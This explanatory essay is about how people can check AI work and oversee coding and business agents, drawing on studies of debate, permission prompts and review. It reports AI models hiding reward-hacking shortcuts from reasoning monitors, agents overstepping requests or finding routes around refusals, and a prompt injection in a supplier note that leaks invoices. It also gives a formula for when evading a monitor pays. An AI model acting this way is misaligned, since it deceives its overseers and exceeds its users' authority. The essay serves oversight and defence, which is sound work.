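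In the best-known experiment, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but software marked any quotation that appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. If someone who had read the story would score 100%, debate closed about 70% of the gap between unaided judges and readers for humans, and 54% for AI judges. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters might also be better at deceiving judges.

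But those judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could show them pieces of it. A patient could usually read her whole scan report and still not know what it meant. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were more capable than the judges.

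Newer work has also had mixed results. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already held strong views. Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AIs than after hearing from one AI adviser. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess. In a game that favors neither side, the stronger player would win about ten times for every loss at that gap. They estimated that the overseer would succeed 52% of the time in debate but only 10% of the time at catching a backdoor hidden in computer code, and both rates fell further as the gap grew. These estimates come from games and fitted curves, so the exact percentages may not apply to real oversight, but they suggest that debate is one of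 the easier cases for an overseer.

In Khan's set-up, software had verified the quotations, so judges could rely on them whoever was talking. A principal who wants to use debate should look for something similar in her own case, such as a document, a calculation or a measurement that either side can point to. A judge who has only two fluent arguments is in the same position as Goldman's novice, trying to tell which expert is right from how well each one argues.

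### When checking is as hard as doing

A principal might hope that people can at least recognise a good plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model gets a pair right if it prefers the proposal the researchers preferred.

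The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of reaching 60%. If ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be roughly one in three. The top score is therefore only weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

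Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which they felt strong confidence, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The test therefore consists of the easier cases, and experts still disagree on nearly a quarter of them.

The scores also don't show who was right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, more time might help both people and models. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals. Its labels come from the soundness scores that peer reviewers had given the finished papers. Those scores are still opinions,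 though the reviewers could see how each idea had turned out.

Judging a research proposal is hard because it requires much of the knowledge needed to write a good one. The judge has to predict what an experiment will find and whether anyone will care. Most of the evidence about a research plan doesn't exist until somebody has tried it, whereas a proof can contain all the evidence that it is right.

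Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, and models may have given too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question. For now, models that write safety proposals fluently do little better than chance when a principal asks them to choose between two.

### Training the expert against the check

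AI developers can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and it sometimes shows a model planning to cheat, such as by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. An obvious response is to penalize such plans. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

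*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made it mention them less in the first run.

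We can use these figures to see what a supervisor would have noticed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, which treats the 26% rise in suspicious features as a rise in actual cheating:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Highest possible catch rate from reading the reasoning | 89% | 64% |

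Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but a supervisor who counted only the shortcuts she could read about would have reported a 10% improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would have reported a much larger one.

The model need not have intended to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, and a shortcut that goes unmentioned escapes the penalty. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives when a model earns reward for completing its task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let g be the extra reward from breaking the rule, d the chance of detection and P the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if

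g > d × P

With a gain of g = 10 from a violation and a penalty of P = 50 if it is detected, the model benefits on average when the chance of detection is below 20%. Suppose the monitor catches 30% of violations at first, so that a violation leaves the model worse off by 5 on average. If training makes the model better at evading the monitor and detection falls to 15%, a violation leaves it better off by 2.5. Baum concludes that more training can therefore make a system less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the problem.

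Human judges can become unreliable in the same way. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of people who had only a few minutes to assess each answer. The models got better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved incorrect answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming. Some surgeons responded to a similar incentive by avoiding sick patients once report cards counted deaths.

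A sound proof checker largely avoids this problem. Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs unless it has a bug, so a model trained to pass it has to learn to produce them. Training would do damage only if the statements to be proved were wrong, because the model would then get good at finding loopholes in them. Developers can safely train against a check to the extent that passing it means doing the job.

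A developer can keep some of the weaker checks out of training and use them only to find out what the model is doing. For this reason, Google now avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who reads about a bad plan there has to resist training the model to stop writing such things. The protection is also incomplete, because a developer who scraps every model that a hidden test flags, and keeps trying until one passes, is selecting for models that pass the test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may pass a test they were never trained on and still behave differently at work.

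### A sorting rule

Before delegating a task, a principal can put these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Can a program decide whether the finished work meets a statement that somebody other than the expert has written?
2. Will the result show whether the work was good, soon enough to act on and before a mistake does serious harm?
3. Have non-experts with the same kind of help judged similar work well in a test that real experts scored?

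If all three answers are no, she has no way to check the work at present.

| How she can check | Example | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By machine | A proof in Lean | The statement may not mean what she thinks |
| By outcome | A weather forecast for tomorrow | A few good results may be luck |
| By assisted judgement | A question about a long document, with verified quotations | The expert may learn to persuade her |
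| Not at all | Which of two research plans is better | She may mistake confidence for evidence |

Most jobs have to be split into parts before a layperson can sort them by how they can be checked. Suppose a company asks an AI system to find a way to make its models more honest. A program can check that the code runs and that the statistics follow from the data. If the system predicts that the method will also work on another model, the company can test that. Someone with AI help may be able to tell whether the written summary matches the results, though the company should first test that person on summaries with known errors. No check yet exists for whether this was the most important problem to work on, so the company has to decide that itself or admit that it is trusting the system's judgment.

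Experts can sometimes make part of their work easier to check. A surgeon who says he removed the whole tumour is asking for trust, but a pathologist can examine the edges of the tissue and report whether cancer cells reach them. An accountant can attach the invoice behind each figure. This takes extra work, which is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and the principal, or someone independent of the expert, will actually look at the evidence.

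She should also ask which part the decision depends on. If a surgeon's lab results are correct but his case for operating rests on a feeling that the lump will become dangerous, checking the results won't help her decide whether to have the operation.

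## Supervising AI agents

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent can use nearly every control described so far, sometimes within an hour. She can write the instruction, decide which files and accounts the agent can reach, approve or refuse particular steps, interrupt it, and accept the result or send it back. Most of the evidence on how well these controls work comes from coding agents, which write and run software, because programmers adopted agents early and researchers can test whether a program works.

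### What supervisors do all day

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from one company. The developers did most of their supervising before and after the agent's work. Some kept a file of standing instructions and a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many worked out a plan with the agent and split the task into pieces small enough to test. One had learned to do this after an agent made a technical decision, lost track of it hours later and made a different one.

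The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. If it went off course, correcting it often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. They found its code harder to review than their own because they hadn't written it. After each correction they had to read everything again, since the agent might have changed something else.

The developers interviewed took shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed its output. They also trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge it. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, though AI systems often make the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary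 adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Interviews can't measure how many errors these shortcuts let through.

Permissions don't determine which permitted actions an agent should take. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained of agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions, or that looked for another route after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from staff use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a program), and it tried to delete versions from the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

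### Approval fatigue

Until recently, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. After dozens of requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Similarly, Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings in a single pop-up without scrolling down.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but they evidently read some of what Claude Code shows them.

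Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment that they understood to be a coding study. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

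An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through, or 5%, so a tired human would add little to the check.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. The comparison is also with people who approve prompts without reading them. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it missed 17%. Anthropic conceded that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

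Smaller studies also suggest that few users read permission prompts carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they did, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

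People can also supervise by interrupting. An Anthropic study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could be because the agent needed less help or because staff paid less attention, and counting interventions can't distinguish the two.

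### Asking less often and showing more

Developers can reduce the number of permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where its actions can't affect anything else. Anthropic found that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A second AI system can then review the actions that need to leave the sandbox.

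OpenAI uses an automated system, instead of a person, to review actions that its coding agent, Codex, requests to take outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Approving the other 720 would have taken a person more than three hours, at 16 seconds each. The automated system approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

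A person can read three prompts properly, but she now depends on a reviewer that she may not be able to inspect or adjust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises this trade-off in commercial agents. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automated check, so that the agent can't use them to mislead the check.

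The approval prompts that remain should show the consequences of approving. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request.

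Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind, made 960 decisions. In the terms used earlier, their results were:

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False override rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
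| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers could learn from the summary that the attachment came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor, but not whether that was allowed. They did better with the summary than with the full log, though that difference could be due to chance. They clearly did better with either than with the short description.

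Reviewers who saw the summary also refused more harmless requests. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful. If only one in 100 were, switching from the short description to the summary would cause about 19 extra needless refusals for each extra harmful action stopped. That is worthwhile if the action could leak customers' data, but not if it could only misname a file. Reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of harmful requests if they were that rare, as Anthropic's testers did.

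### Thirty-six programmers and a hidden bug

Even a supervisor who approves nothing along the way has to decide whether to accept the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

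They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

One task was to calculate what a club member owed from a list of charges. The code should have added approved charges, ignored cancelled ones and subtracted refunds, but it ignored the refunds too. With some made-up figures, we can see which checks would reveal this:

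| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of 40 and 60 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, plus a cancelled charge of 30 | 100 | 100 |
| An approved charge of 100 and a refund of 100 | 0 | 100 |

The supervisor learns nothing about refunds by rerunning the first test. The second test is more thoughtful but checks the wrong risk. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help either, because the request doesn't specify what could be wrong. The third test exposes the bug immediately, and anyone who has returned a purchase could think of it.

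In 65 of the 71 cases where participants failed, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 23, the checking stayed generic. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. Participants fixed the refund bug, which was the easiest to find, 75% of the time, and the hardest one 8% of the time.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their checks better, though getting used to the tasks may also have helped.

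A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of hidden defects both before and after a visible failure. The pattern fits the older complacency experiments, in which people monitored automation poorly when it was consistently reliable, but Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call it only suggestive.

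### Can a company manage agents like staff?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor who delegates the work gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators. She also has to follow a long stream of actions that the agent produces faster than she can read. The paper warns that developers who treat users' approvals as a sign of success may train agents to win approval from tired people.

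Their argument requires only that the agent make ordinary mistakes, not that it have bad motives. They reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use sensibly, because a search engine returns a page to read while an agent asks for authority to act. The evidence is strong for fatigue within a session but much weaker for a lasting loss of skill, and Dissanayake's participants improved once they got feedback. A year-long trial could help settle whether the loss lasts by randomly assigning some people to supervise agents and others to do the work by hand, then testing both groups on planted errors. If the supervisors caught as many errors as the others, the claim of lasting damage would look wrong.

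The journalist Timothy B. Lee takes a more relaxed view in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He agrees that approving each step works badly, and he gave Claude Code blanket permission for commands he was tired of approving. But he argues that companies don't control their employees that way either. They give a new employee a key to her own office but not to everyone else's, review important proposals before acting on them, and try out changes on a few customers first. Some of this is easier with agents, because a company can create a separate copy for each task, give it only the files it needs and delete it afterwards.

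Lee accepts that agents may scheme, but notes that organisations already guard against executives who do. He argues that an agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it will still take months, so a week's review adds little delay. This is convincing for factories but less so for refunds, trades and emails, which take effect immediately. He also expects companies in high-stakes industries to keep human review despite competition. Individual programmers have been less careful, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, though many of those sessions may involve little risk.

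Lee doesn't believe in superintelligence, and a reader replied that his argument depends on this, because a capable enough agent could break out of its sandbox or persuade people to approve its plans. Lee's conclusion would be hard to maintain if agents regularly escaped well-built sandboxes, or if experienced reviewers regularly missed harmful changes that an agent had disguised.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that people can control a system without out-thinking it, using methods such as restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes. For example, a person can cap a trading algorithm's exposure without understanding the algorithm. They regard the risk of an AI system having dangerous goals of its own as speculative, and they prefer defences that would work even if it did. They expect organisations to adopt AI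 slowly in high-stakes work, which would leave time to build such defences. Their case would be much weaker if companies gave agents many important jobs where any limit strict enough to prevent serious harm would also prevent the useful work.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a position somewhere between these. According to The Next Web's "Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks", he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This is a sensible starting point when nobody can establish an agent's motives, because security staff can restrict an insider's access without first deciding whether she is loyal. The right to stop an agent helps less if nobody notices the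 problem in time or if half-finished work causes damage of its own.

### The legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

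These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Many agents will never be subject to them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but an ordinary customer service agent only if it feeds into decisions such as those on credit or insurance. They don't list coding agents as high-risk, so most of the experiments described here concern agents that Article 14 doesn't cover.

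Gardhouse and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems built to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

In 2022, the technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies ask of them. The policies could then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

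Anthropic's experiment shows that a company could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every command its agent runs, even though that person might stop only one dangerous command in seven. A company can also easily document that its overseers are "aware" of automation bias, although staying aware is hard. Still, Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a regulator could insist on measured catch rates before accepting that a company has provided it. Scrapping the duty would remove that possibility, along with the overseer's right to a working stop button. Courts can also hold companies liable for harm their agents cause, which gives developers a reason to prevent failures that no overseer would notice.

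### Delegating one task

Take a wholesaler who receives 600 supplier invoices a month. The owner isn't an accountant or a programmer. She wants an agent to compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note, list anything that doesn't match, prepare the payments and send summary totals to the auditor. She could set it up like this:

| | What she decides |
|---|---|
| Allowed without asking | Reading copies of the invoices, orders and delivery notes, writing in one new folder, and drafting payments |
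| Blocked | Changing the originals, contacting suppliers, using other websites, and editing its own permissions or activity log |
| Always needs her approval | Releasing the month's payments, paying a new supplier or a changed bank account, and sending the totals to the auditor |
| Automatic limits | €5,000 per payment and €200,000 per month |
| Planted errors | 30 altered invoices for the agent to find, and five errors in its report for her to find |
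| Undo path | Untouched originals, and a one-day delay before payments leave the bank |

The payment software or the bank should enforce the limits, since the agent may not follow instructions. She also tells the agent to put unclear cases on a separate list instead of resolving them. In most months, she will have only a handful of requests to approve, so she can read them. The request to send the totals should show the file's contents and the records they came from, not just the file's name.

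**Planted errors.** A colleague makes the 30 altered invoices and keeps a list of them. Some charge twice for the same delivery, some have the wrong price, and some give a different bank account. An agent that misses one in ten errors of this kind has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding all 30. A perfect score is good evidence that the agent misses fewer than that, provided the real errors resemble the planted ones. If it misses three, she should have someone check the other invoices by hand.

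The colleague also puts five errors into the agent's finished report to see whether the owner notices them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice, and suggest a break, a change of reviewer or retraining when errors are missed. Five errors is a small test, but after six months she will have results for 30. The colleague must remove every planted error before any money moves.

She can check the agent's work without repeating it. She can pick a rule that matters and create a case that would expose a mistake, as the programmers who tested a refund did. For instance, if a supplier sends an invoice for €100 and then a credit note for €100, the wholesaler should owe nothing.

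She should test the undo path before she needs it by restoring the folder from the originals and cancelling a €1 payment. She can cancel a wrong payment during the one-day delay, but she can't recall an email from the auditor's inbox, so the agent always needs her approval to send one. For the first run, she can switch off the payment function, give the agent last month's invoices, which her bookkeeper has already checked and paid, and compare the agent's results with the bookkeeper's.
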